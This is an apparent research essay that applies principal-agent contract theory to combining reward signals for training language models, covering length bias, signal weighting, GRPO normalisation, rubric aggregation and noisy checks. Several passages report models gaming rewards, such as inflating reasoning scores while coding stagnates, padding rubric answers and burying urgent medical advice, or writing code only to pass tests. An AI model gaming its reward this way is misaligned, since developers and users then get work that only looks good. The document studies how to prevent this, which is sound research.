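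Boards may have reasons not to filter luck out of pay, so pay for luck doesn't prove that they are bad at filtering. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* suggests that many bonuses are discretionary and that a lucky company finds it easier to keep its promises about pay. Holmström adds that oil companies generally shouldn't remove the whole effect of the oil price from their executives' pay. Executives can't control the price, but they decide how the company responds to it, so removing the whole effect would distort investment.

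Laboratory experiments can exclude such reasons. In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) gave one player, the principal, $7 and the chance to win another $6 on the roll of a die. The principal started with one winning number, and a second player, the agent, had $13 and could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She saw how many numbers the agent had bought, and could then pay 25 cents for every dollar she wanted to take away from him, up to $4. Since she already knew the agent's effort, she could learn nothing more about it from the roll, so she should have ignored the roll.

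When principals saw the roll before deciding, winning reduced the punishment by $0.67, or about a third, while each number the agent had bought reduced it by only $0.36. Losing therefore raised the punishment by as much as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When the experimenters hid the roll until after the decision, each number bought reduced the punishment by $0.57, although the difference from $0.36 was only marginally significant.

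Disappointment doesn't fully explain the result. Brownback and Kuhn also asked 99 outsiders, who had no stake in the roll, to set punishments at their own expense. Relative to effort, luck influenced them as strongly as it influenced the principals. Another 100 outsiders guessed how many numbers the agent bought on average over the whole experiment, and they guessed 0.16 higher if they had seen a lucky roll. Most principals also didn't try to avoid the influence of luck by deciding before they saw the roll. Nearly 90 per cent chose to see it first when doing so was free, and 30 per cent paid to see it.

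If a reviewer rating patches for a training reward knows that a patch passed its tests, her opinion will probably shift towards the test result. Her verdict then adds less independent information. The experiments suggest hiding the test result from the reviewer and combining the two signals afterwards by formula.

### Difficulty and leniency

A training reward can correct for task difficulty in the same way. A developer can estimate difficulty from how often other attempts at the same task succeed and subtract that success rate from the result of each attempt. The model does not choose its tasks, so it cannot raise the corrected reward by making them look harder.

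Difficulty is also safe to subtract because adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy under the usual training objective, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. In the exponential formula for that policy, the amount multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised. An error in the estimate of difficulty therefore doesn't favour one response over another. The correction can still make the updates less noisy, as baselines in gradient estimation do.

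Raters differ in leniency, which also has little to do with the answer. Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) review evidence that supervisors in many organisations systematically overrate their staff. Leniency that all raters share adds no noise, because it raises every score equally, but differences between raters do. If those differences account for 36 per cent of the error variance in the ratings, a developer who knows each rater's leniency exactly has a signal with $\rho = 0.6$ and can remove that 36 per cent.

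A designer can estimate each rater's leniency from their average score if she assigns answers to raters at random. If one rater receives the best answers, subtracting that rater's average would also subtract real quality. Asking one rater to compare two answers avoids this problem because leniency raises both scores. No correction helps if a lenient rater gives nearly every answer the top mark, because the scores don't separate good answers from bad ones.

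### Length bias in ratings

People and the models trained to imitate them tend to prefer longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this preference contributes to reinforcement learning from human feedback in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained models on three sets of preferences: answers to general questions, answers to technical questions, and dialogues. They then grouped the outputs into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin.

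Singhal and colleagues found that training with a learned reward raised the average length of answers to general questions from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared outputs of similar length, only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained, against 27 per cent for dialogues and 53 per cent for technical questions. They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On general questions, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56 per cent of cases, against 58 per cent with the learned reward. The judges may have favoured length, but the learned reward still did hardly better than the length formula.

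The obvious remedy is to balance the preference data so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. On general questions, this changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Either the reward model had learned little besides length, or the balancing had removed something useful. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative.

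### Length is part of the answer

The formula for $\beta$ relied on $y$ being independent of the action. Length does not meet this condition, because the model chooses how much to write and a more thorough answer usually needs more words.

Suppose a rater's score is $s = q + \gamma L + \eta$, where $q$ is the answer's real quality, $L$ is its length and $\eta$ is unrelated noise. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the causal effect on the score of each unit of added length when quality stays the same. Suppose also that quality rises with length in the data, by $\alpha$ per unit on average. A regression of scores on length then has slope $\alpha + \gamma$. Subtracting $(\alpha + \gamma)L$ from the score removes the rater's bias but also penalizes length without justification, leaving $q - \alpha L + \eta$.

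For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.2 and $\alpha$ be 0.3 per 100 tokens. The table shows how the reward changes when the model adds 100 tokens.

| Reward | 100 tokens of padding | 100 tokens that raise quality by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Corrected by the causal effect, 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Corrected by the regression slope, 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Only the causal correction rewards each addition according to its real value. Correcting by the regression slope penalizes the padding but also trains the model to leave out the useful explanation.

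A developer could estimate $\gamma$ by lengthening answers without changing their content and asking the same kind of rater to score both versions. She could also collect careful expert judgments of a sample and regress the rater's errors, $s - q$, on length, which gives $\gamma$ if the experts do not share the rater's bias. Regressing the scores themselves on length cannot separate $\gamma$ from $\alpha$, however much data she has.

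The best-known correction for length comes from a benchmark, not from training. AlpacaEval uses a language model as a judge to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. They predicted the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero.

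The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Before it, a version of GPT-4 won between 22.9 and 64.3 per cent of comparisons, depending on whether the prompt asked for a short or a detailed answer. Afterwards it won between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement fell just short of conventional significance ($p = 0.07$).

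Dubois and colleagues also showed that the regression can wrongly attribute the effect of poor quality to length. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the bad answers were now also the short ones, the regression attributed their losses to length, and the length correction raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. Shrinking the length term towards zero reduced it to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

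### What the corrections achieve

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) built the correction into the reward model, which produces two scores. One is trained to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. This reduced the correlation with length to −0.03, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. Accuracy rose from 39.3 to 45.4 per cent where people had preferred the shorter answer, but fell from 86.8 to 82.4 per cent where they had preferred the longer one. At similar lengths, human raters preferred the answers of models trained this way to those of models trained with a length penalty. But zero correlation is the right target only if length has no real value, so the method doesn't isolate $\gamma$.

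Other methods leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores. *CoLD* (2025), which addresses length bias in grading mathematical steps, lists a penalty proportional to length and a method that subtracts the estimated average reward for steps of similar length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared these two methods with their own. They found neurons in the reward model whose activity follows length or one of four other surface features, such as bold text, and fixed those neurons at their median values. The table gives one reward model's accuracy on a benchmark that separates cases where the better answer has the more elaborate style from cases where it has the plainer one.

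| Correction | Better answer is more elaborate | Better answer is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The local regression nearly reversed the bias without improving overall accuracy. It assumes that any part of the reward that varies with length is bias, which is the same mistake as subtracting $\alpha + \gamma$. Fixing the neurons avoided this trade-off but corrected almost nothing on this reward model. It did better with a second reward model. When Shinoda and colleagues trained a chatbot on that model's preferences, fixing the neurons raised the chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5 to 50.1 per cent, and the length-controlled rate from 37.5 to 41.9. The length penalty raised the length-controlled rate more,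 to 44.5 per cent, but lowered the ordinary rate to 40.2.

Shinoda and colleagues describe their method as causal, and fixing a neuron does show what it contributes to the reward. But they chose the neurons by their correlation with the surface features, so some may also respond to real quality.

Lamparth and colleagues tested the local regression by having five corrected reward models choose the best of several answers. Across all of AlpacaEval's instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their previous preference for either longer or shorter answers. On a set of mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. Training depends on comparisons within a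 prompt, because differences between prompts cancel out. A developer should therefore estimate the effect of length among answers to the same prompt.

Even a good estimate can become wrong during training. Chen and colleagues observe that the relation between reward and length keeps changing as the model's writing changes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that will improve the trained model from one that will make it worse, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, expressed confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

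### Correction and penalty

A correction for length and a penalty on length can have the same formula, the score minus a number times the length. The number should equal the rater's length bias in a correction, whereas in a penalty it should reflect the resources that length uses, such as the reader's time or computing power, regardless of who the rater is.

Lamparth and colleagues show what can happen when a developer picks the size of a length penalty without the measurements needed to set it. They trained a small language model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The largest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average and left scores on a multiple-choice test unchanged. But accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at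 the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change, probably because expressing doubt takes extra words.

A correction for length bias and a length penalty can even change scores in opposite directions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs that some reward models trained to have no length bias overcorrect and score long answers too low. A correction for such a model must raise the scores of long answers, whereas a length penalty would lower them further.

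## How much weight each signal should get

Holmström's theorem doesn't determine how much weight a principal should give each signal she has chosen. Holmström also warns that even an informative signal may not help if she restricts herself to simple pay rules, such as linear ones.

Most developers combine a judge's grades only by adding or averaging the raw scores, with weights if some criteria matter more than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this as the default.

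A weighted sum can make an informative signal useless. Suppose careful and careless bug fixes both change 20 lines of code on average, but careful fixes stay close to 20 while careless ones change about 5 or about 35. The line count is then good evidence of care. But adding a multiple of the line count to the test result raises the reward by the same average amount for both kinds of fix, so the extra term adds only noise. A step function that adds a bonus for patches of 10 to 30 lines would reward care.

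### Sensitivity and precision

Banker and Datar (1989), in *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation*, worked out the weights for a linear combination of signals. A signal's weight should grow with its sensitivity (how strongly its average responds to the agent's action) and its precision (the inverse of its noise variance).

The result is easy to derive when the noise is normal and independent across signals. Let each signal be $y_i = k_i e + \varepsilon_i$, where $k_i$ is its sensitivity to effort $e$ and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its noise. The logarithm of the joint density is a constant minus $\sum_i (y_i - k_i e)^2 / 2\sigma_i^2$. Its derivative with respect to effort is the ratio $f_a/f$ from the pay condition, with $e$ as the action:

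$$\frac{f_e}{f} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,(y_i - k_i e).$$

The signals affect the best pay only through this expression, so the principal can combine them into a single index that weights each signal by $k_i/\sigma_i^2$. Pay can still be a curved function of that index, depending on the agent's utility function.

The same weights give the least noisy linear measure of effort, even if the noise isn't normal. Minimising $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$ with $\sum_i w_i k_i$ fixed again gives weights proportional to $k_i/\sigma_i^2$. Statisticians call this generalized least squares. *Aggregation and Measurement Errors in Performance Evaluation* (2004) identifies the resulting measure as the best proxy for an agent's hidden acts under linear contracts, normal noise and a standard form of risk aversion.

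For example, let signal A have $k = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and signal B have $k = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 8$. The best weights are 1 for A and 0.25 for B, although B responds twice as strongly to effort. The table shows the noise variance of different sums, each rescaled so that one more unit of effort raises it by one.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
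| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.32 |

The principal gains nothing from B if she weights the signals equally. Weighting them by sensitivity alone is worse for her than ignoring B.

Correlated errors change the weights and can make them negative, as in the earlier correction for luck. Suppose a judge model grades an answer on ten criteria, each as sensitive and as noisy as one independent test, and the judge's errors on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5. Together, the ten grades provide as much information as 1.8 independent tests, so each grade should get a weight of 0.18 if the test has a weight of 1. A developer who adds up all eleven results gives the judge more than five times the influence it should have.

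A trained model doesn't have to be paid extra for bearing risk. But noise in the reward makes it harder to tell better attempts from worse ones, so weighting the signals to keep noise low is probably useful in training.

### Putting rewards on a common scale

Test results, ratings and word counts come in different units, so people often rescale them before adding them up. If the principal divides each signal by the standard deviation of its noise, the signal's sensitivity becomes $k/\sigma$ and its noise variance becomes 1, so its best weight is $k/\sigma$. Equal weights are therefore right only if $k/\sigma$ is the same for every signal.

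In the example, $k/\sigma$ is 1 for A and 0.71 for B, and equal weights after rescaling do almost as well as the best weights, with a noise variance of 0.69. But equal weights do badly when one signal is much weaker. With two signals, if the weaker one's $k/\sigma$ is less than 41 per cent of the stronger one's, adding it at equal weight increases the noise, and the principal would do better to drop it.

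Developers train many language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales rewards. It samples a group of attempts at the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the attempt's advantage, which determines how much more or less likely the update makes that attempt. Developers with several rewards usually add them up and normalise the total.

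In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that adding rewards before normalising them loses information. With two attempts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although one attempt has earned both rewards. GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds the results, and rescales them across the whole batch of prompts. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41.

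GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the experiments. In one, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent compared with GRPO, and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, another small model scored 29.4 per cent with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO, and it exceeded its length limit less often with GDPO. Larger models gained less, and GRPO was slightly ahead on some benchmarks.

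Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger number of distinct advantage values that GDPO preserves. The informativeness principle gives a reason to doubt this explanation, because a useless signal can also increase this number. Including the noisy log line alongside the test result would do so without adding any information about the quality of a fix.

Separate normalisation also changes the weights, but not in the way that Banker and Datar's result implies they should change. The standard deviation within a group reflects real differences between attempts as well as noise, and for a pass/fail reward it depends on how many attempts pass. If 1 attempt in 16 passes, its advantage from that reward is 3.75. If 8 in 16 pass, each passing attempt gets 0.97. A reward's influence therefore rises when success is rare, whether or not success is good evidence of quality.

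Developers can still multiply the normalised rewards by their own weights, as *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) does in training a search agent. To base those weights on sensitivity and precision, they would need a sample of attempts whose real quality they know.

### Ranking whole sets of signals

Kim's criterion ranks one set of signals above another if its likelihood ratios are more spread out, assuming the principal uses each set in the best way. The likelihood ratio is $f_L/f_H$, which is high for results that suggest careless work and always averages 1 when the agent works carefully. One set's ratios are more spread out than another's if they can be produced by splitting the other's values into more extreme ones with the same average.

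Adding the reviewer to the freelance programmer's contract spreads out the ratio in this way. With the tests alone, the ratio is 0.5 after a pass and 3 after a failure. With the reviewer's verdict as well, a pass gives 0.36 if the reviewer approves the work and 0.83 if the reviewer rejects it, and a failure gives 2.1 or 5. The client can then put the heaviest penalty on rejected failures, which rarely follow careful work. For independent normal signals, the spread depends only on the sum of $k^2/\sigma^2$, so Kim's criterion can rank any two sets of them. The sum is 1 for signal A, 0.5 for signal B, and 1.5 for both together.

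Other pairs of signals have no ranking. The client's tests fail 20 per cent of careful fixes and 60 per cent of careless ones. Suppose a more lenient set of tests fails 10 and 40 per cent. Its ratios are 0.67 for a pass and 4 for a failure, compared with 0.5 and 3 for the original tests. The original tests have the lowest ratio and the lenient tests have the highest, so neither set is a spread of the other. The client pays 4.25 on average with either set because the programmer has square-root utility, but with other preferences one set could be better. The weaker criterion in *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* can often rank such pairs using the third derivative of the inverse of the agent's utility function, which is zero for the programmer.

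### Limits on pay and limits on rewards

Real contracts usually limit how little or how much the agent can receive. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that such limits can make an informative signal worthless. In the paper's basic model, the agent is indifferent to risk and pay must stay between zero and a maximum. The best contract pays nothing if output is below a threshold and the maximum if output is above it. An additional signal can improve this contract only by moving the threshold, so it has value only if it changes the likelihood ratio at the threshold.

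A signal can therefore be informative at almost every level of output and still have no value. How much creditors recover in a bankruptcy may reveal a lot about a manager's effort, but the company has usually dismissed him by then and can't punish him further. Chaigneau and colleagues conclude that companies with limits on pay should invest in further signals only when results are moderate. The same logic holds for a risk-averse manager wherever a limit binds. Kim's criterion is also stricter than necessary in such cases. According to *Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems*, a model with two outcomes and a binding lower limit on pay requires comparing likelihood ratios only for the good outcome.

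Demougin and Fluet (1998) derive an even simpler contract in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*. If the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal can't impose unlimited penalties, she can reduce all her signals to a single pass-or-fail result without losing anything. With several independent checks, and suitably diminishing returns to effort, the agent should get a bonus only if he passes all of them, so failing one check is treated the same as failing several.

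Suppose careful work passes each of five checks with probability 0.9, careless work passes each with probability 0.7, and pay can't fall below zero. The table gives the average bonus that makes careful work worthwhile, as a multiple of what care costs the agent.

| Bonus rule | Average bonus |
|---|---|
| A fixed amount for each check passed | 4.5 |
| One bonus for passing at least four checks | 2.4 |
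| One bonus for passing all five checks | 1.4 |

Paying for each check costs the principal as much as using only one of the five.

Coding rewards often take this all-or-nothing form, with 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise, but Demougin and Fluet's result doesn't justify them. The principal in their model wants to pay the agent less, but a reward costs a developer nothing. Their agent also understands the contract before he acts, while a policy has to learn from differences between its own attempts. If none of its attempts passes every test, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing. This is a good reason for partial credit, and the contract model leaves it out.

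Limits also appear in rewards based on rubrics. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for one prompt, and a judge model decides which criteria a response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses the term "explicit aggregation" for combining the separate verdicts with a formula, typically a weighted sum divided by the total weight. One version subtracts points for faults and then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the desirable criteria are worth 10 points and the possible faults 5. A response that earns 3 points and loses 3 gets a reward of 0, and so does one that earns 3 and loses all 5. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the total of 15 points, so the same two responses get 0.33 and 0.20.

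Clipping a reward can waste an informative signal, much as a limit on pay can. This comparison is an inference, since Chaigneau and colleagues write only about contracts. It is also imperfect, because law or the parties' wealth often fixes the bounds on pay, whereas a developer chooses the bounds of her reward and can change the formula if they hide a useful difference.

### When a sum has the wrong form

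Holmström shows that if two signals are independent for any given action, $f_a/f$ is the sum of one term for each signal. This supports adding signals together, but each term can be a curved function of its signal. For instance, if a judge's scores are occasionally far off, an extreme score is weaker evidence than its size suggests, so the term should level off. The method in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* uses a function of roughly this shape, which keeps the differences between middling scores and flattens those beyond the group's typical low and high scores.

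A sum of separate rewards for each signal is not the right contract if the meaning of one signal depends on another. Suppose the reviewer can judge a patch only if it passes the tests. Among patches that pass, she approves 80 per cent of careful fixes and 40 per cent of careless ones. Among those that fail, she approves 30 per cent of both kinds, so her verdict gives no information about care. The table compares the client's best contract with the best one that adds a fixed amount of utility for a pass and another for an approval. The programmer's preferences are the same as before.

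| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Best payment | Best payment with a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, reviewer approves | 4 | 5.35 | 5.29 |
| Tests pass, reviewer rejects | 0.67 | 3.21 | 3.57 |
| Tests fail, reviewer approves | 0.33 | 1.36 | 2.01 |
| Tests fail, reviewer rejects | 0.33 | 1.36 | 1.02 |

The best contract counts the reviewer's verdict only if the patch passes the tests. If the contract instead pays on the sum of the two signals, an approval doubles the payment for a failed patch, even though approval of a failed patch is no evidence of care. The client still gets almost four fifths of what the reviewer could save her under the sum, because the programmer can only choose between careful and careless work. If he could also learn to get broken patches approved, the sum would pay him to do it.

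*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2025) tested a gate of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Each attempt earned one point for correct format and one for passing all the tests. If it passed, it also earned up to one point for the quality of its reasoning, as scored by a separate reward model. Without the gate, a broken program with a perfect reasoning score would tie with a working program whose reasoning scored zero.

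The gated reward raised the model's average on coding benchmarks from 50.4 to 58.5 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent for training on tests and format alone. In shorter runs of 500 steps, adding the reasoning score without a gate gave the worst results. The score neared its maximum within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict gate.

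The likelihood-ratio argument explains only part of this. Fan and colleagues consider reasoning scores noisy when the program is wrong, which is a reason to give them less weight. But they also note that a missing import can make a program fail despite good reasoning, so the score is probably still informative after a failure. A small weight should then work better than none, but the strict gate, which ignores the score after a failure, gave better results. The formula assumes a fixed relation between signal and action, but the model changed that relation by learning to raise the score.

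A gate can also make better use of successful attempts. When every attempt in a group passes the tests, the test reward gives them all an advantage of zero, but the reasoning score can still distinguish between them.

### Length and format as goals

Some terms in a reward, such as a length penalty or a required format, represent goals rather than evidence about the quality of the work. Their weights have to depend on how much the developer values each goal, not on sensitivity and precision.

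A model may not follow the developer's priorities even when the weights reflect them. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a small model both for answering math problems correctly and for using at most 4,000 tokens, it reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. With a larger model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers on AIME. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the limit's effect.

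They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, the larger model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With this condition in place, lowering the weight on length steadily relaxed the limit. The condition fits what a user wants, because a short wrong answer is of little use, but that reason concerns the value of the result rather than evidence of effort.

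Adding a second goal to a reward doesn't always harm the first. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) describes small models trained with and without an automatic measure of code quality in the reward. Correctness was about the same either way. For one of the models, people compared 159 pairs of solutions without knowing which version had written which, and preferred the solution from the version trained for quality in 78.6 per cent of cases.

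### Rubrics that let one criterion make up for another

In a rubric reward, how the criteria are combined can matter a lot, even when the criteria themselves stay the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, using rubric criteria as the reward. It measured coverage, the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training, and appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training. A language model graded both. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter model.

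| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

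Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. According to the paper, this happened because a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn the same credit, though the reminder is much easier to produce. In one case, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters of other text.

The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Harmless rewording changed it by about 1 point. When the same criteria were grouped and every criterion in a group had to be met, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

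The likelihood-ratio argument fits these results fairly well. Advice about fluids is some evidence of a good answer if the answer also gets the urgency right, but very little if it doesn't. Adding up scores for each checklist item can't capture this dependence, whatever the weights, but grouping the items can. So can having a judge read the whole checklist and give one score, which *Rubrics as Rewards* calls implicit aggregation.

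The strictest form of grouping merges all the criteria into one group and, like Demougin and Fluet's contract, gives credit only for meeting every requirement. When the researchers trained a model this way, appropriateness was 36.9, as good as with several groups, but coverage fell to 33.5. In about two thirds of the groups of attempts, every attempt received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from them. Partial credit within several groups did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the benefit of grouping doesn't depend on requiring the model to meet every criterion in a group.

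None of the trained models in the table regained the untrained model's appropriateness. The group scores are still added up, so extra material can earn credit in one group after a failure in another. The results also vary by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria or rewriting them one by one recovered little of the loss, and only grouping and rewriting them together recovered more. In writing, the plain weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the paper leaves open why.

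## Which assumptions about the agent fail for a trained model

In Holmström's theorem, an extra signal saves the principal money by reducing the risk the agent has to bear. A developer gets no such saving when training a model, because the model's policy is risk-neutral. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write the goal of training as the expected reward over prompts and responses, so a guaranteed reward of 1 counts the same as an even chance of 0 or 2.

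Harris and Raviv (1979) proved in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* that monitoring a risk-neutral agent brings the principal no gain. The agent can pay her a fixed fee and keep the whole result $x$. If the fee equals her average share under a contract that uses extra signals, she gets that share for certain, and the agent can work as before for the same average pay or do something he likes better.

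The same is true of the freelance programmer. Suppose his utility equals the payment, careful work still costs him 1, and he still needs an average of 4. The client can pay 4.5 when the tests pass and 2 when they fail. Careful work then earns 4 on average and careless work 3. The difference covers the cost of careful work, so he works carefully. The client pays exactly what she would pay if she could see the quality of the fix, so a reviewer could not save her anything.

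Two other premises about pay fail. A reward of 10 costs a developer no more than a reward of 1, and a policy cannot refuse training, so the developer would not have to compensate it for bearing risk even if it were risk-averse.

However, Harris and Raviv's proof assumes that both parties observe the payoff $x$, which is usually false in training. A developer usually cannot observe the real value of a patch, so another signal may help her reward the right behaviour, for a reason unrelated to risk. If code written only to pass the tests passes as often as a careful fix, the reward cannot favour the careful fix unless it also uses another signal, such as the judgement of a reviewer who can tell the two apart.

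### Noise costs attempts

When the tests already favour careful fixes over careless ones, a reviewer can change how many attempts the training needs, but not which kind of fix earns the higher average reward.

Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, sample attempts and multiply each reward by $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the direction in which the parameters must move to make that attempt more likely. The average of these products is the update. Suppose the reward is $r + \zeta$, where the noise $\zeta$ averages zero for every response. Then

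$$\mathbb{E}[(r+\zeta)\,\nabla\log\pi] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi] + \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\zeta \mid x,y]\;\nabla\log\pi\,\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

The noise leaves the expected update unchanged but adds $\mathbb{E}[\zeta^2\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2]$ to the update's variance. Averaging over $N$ attempts divides the variance by $N$, so if noise doubles the variance, the developer needs twice as many attempts for an equally precise update.

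One half of Holmström's theorem, that an uninformative signal should be ignored, therefore still holds for a trained model, but for a different reason. Suppose the developer adds the log line, which copies the test result with random errors, to a reward based on the tests. Once the test result is known, the log line's probabilities are the same for every response. She can replace its contribution to the reward with the average for that test result. This leaves every response's expected reward unchanged and removes noise, which lowers the variance of the update. Holmström's argument has the same form, but it reduces the agent's risk rather than the update's variance.

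The other half still holds in a weaker form. For any reward built from a set of signals, we can divide the squared gap between its averages for careful and careless fixes by its variance among careful fixes. The largest value this ratio can reach is $V$, the quantity that determined the cost of the freelance programmer's risk. The number of attempts needed to detect the gap is roughly proportional to $1/V$, so adding the reviewer to the tests, which raises $V$ from 1 to 1.38, cuts that number by about 28 per cent. This saves the developer money only if a review costs less than 38 per cent of what it costs to generate and test an attempt. Otherwise, running more attempts is cheaper.

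### A check that errs at random

Suppose a pass/fail check gives the wrong verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not the response is correct. A correct response receives an average reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and an incorrect one receives $\varepsilon$, so the gap shrinks from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$. If the variance of the reward stays about the same, the number of attempts needed to detect the gap grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

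| Error rate | Gap in average reward | Attempts needed, relative to a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |

At an error rate of 0.5 the check gives no information about whether an answer is correct, and above that it rewards wrong answers more than right ones. When half the responses are correct, errors don't change the variance of the reward, and an error rate of 0.1 multiplies the number of attempts needed by 1.56. When only a tenth are correct, errors also raise the variance, and the same error rate multiplies the number by 2.6.

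Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. They give a general formula for the gap between a check's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect responses. If the check accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect responses and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the gap is $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30 per cent, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

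Random errors can also lower the accuracy at which training settles, if the objective penalizes movement away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, a reward gap of 1 between correct and incorrect responses multiplies the odds of a correct response by 7.4. An error rate of 0.1 shrinks the gap to 0.8, which multiplies the odds by only 5.0. A developer who knows the error rate can divide the reward by 0.8 to restore the gap, but this also magnifies the noise.

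In one surveyed study, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same gap. Code models trained with a gap of 0.3 reached 14.6 per cent when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 per cent when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 per cent with clean rewards. Variance may explain part of this, because when most attempts fail, accepting failures at random makes more rewards wrong than rejecting successes at random.

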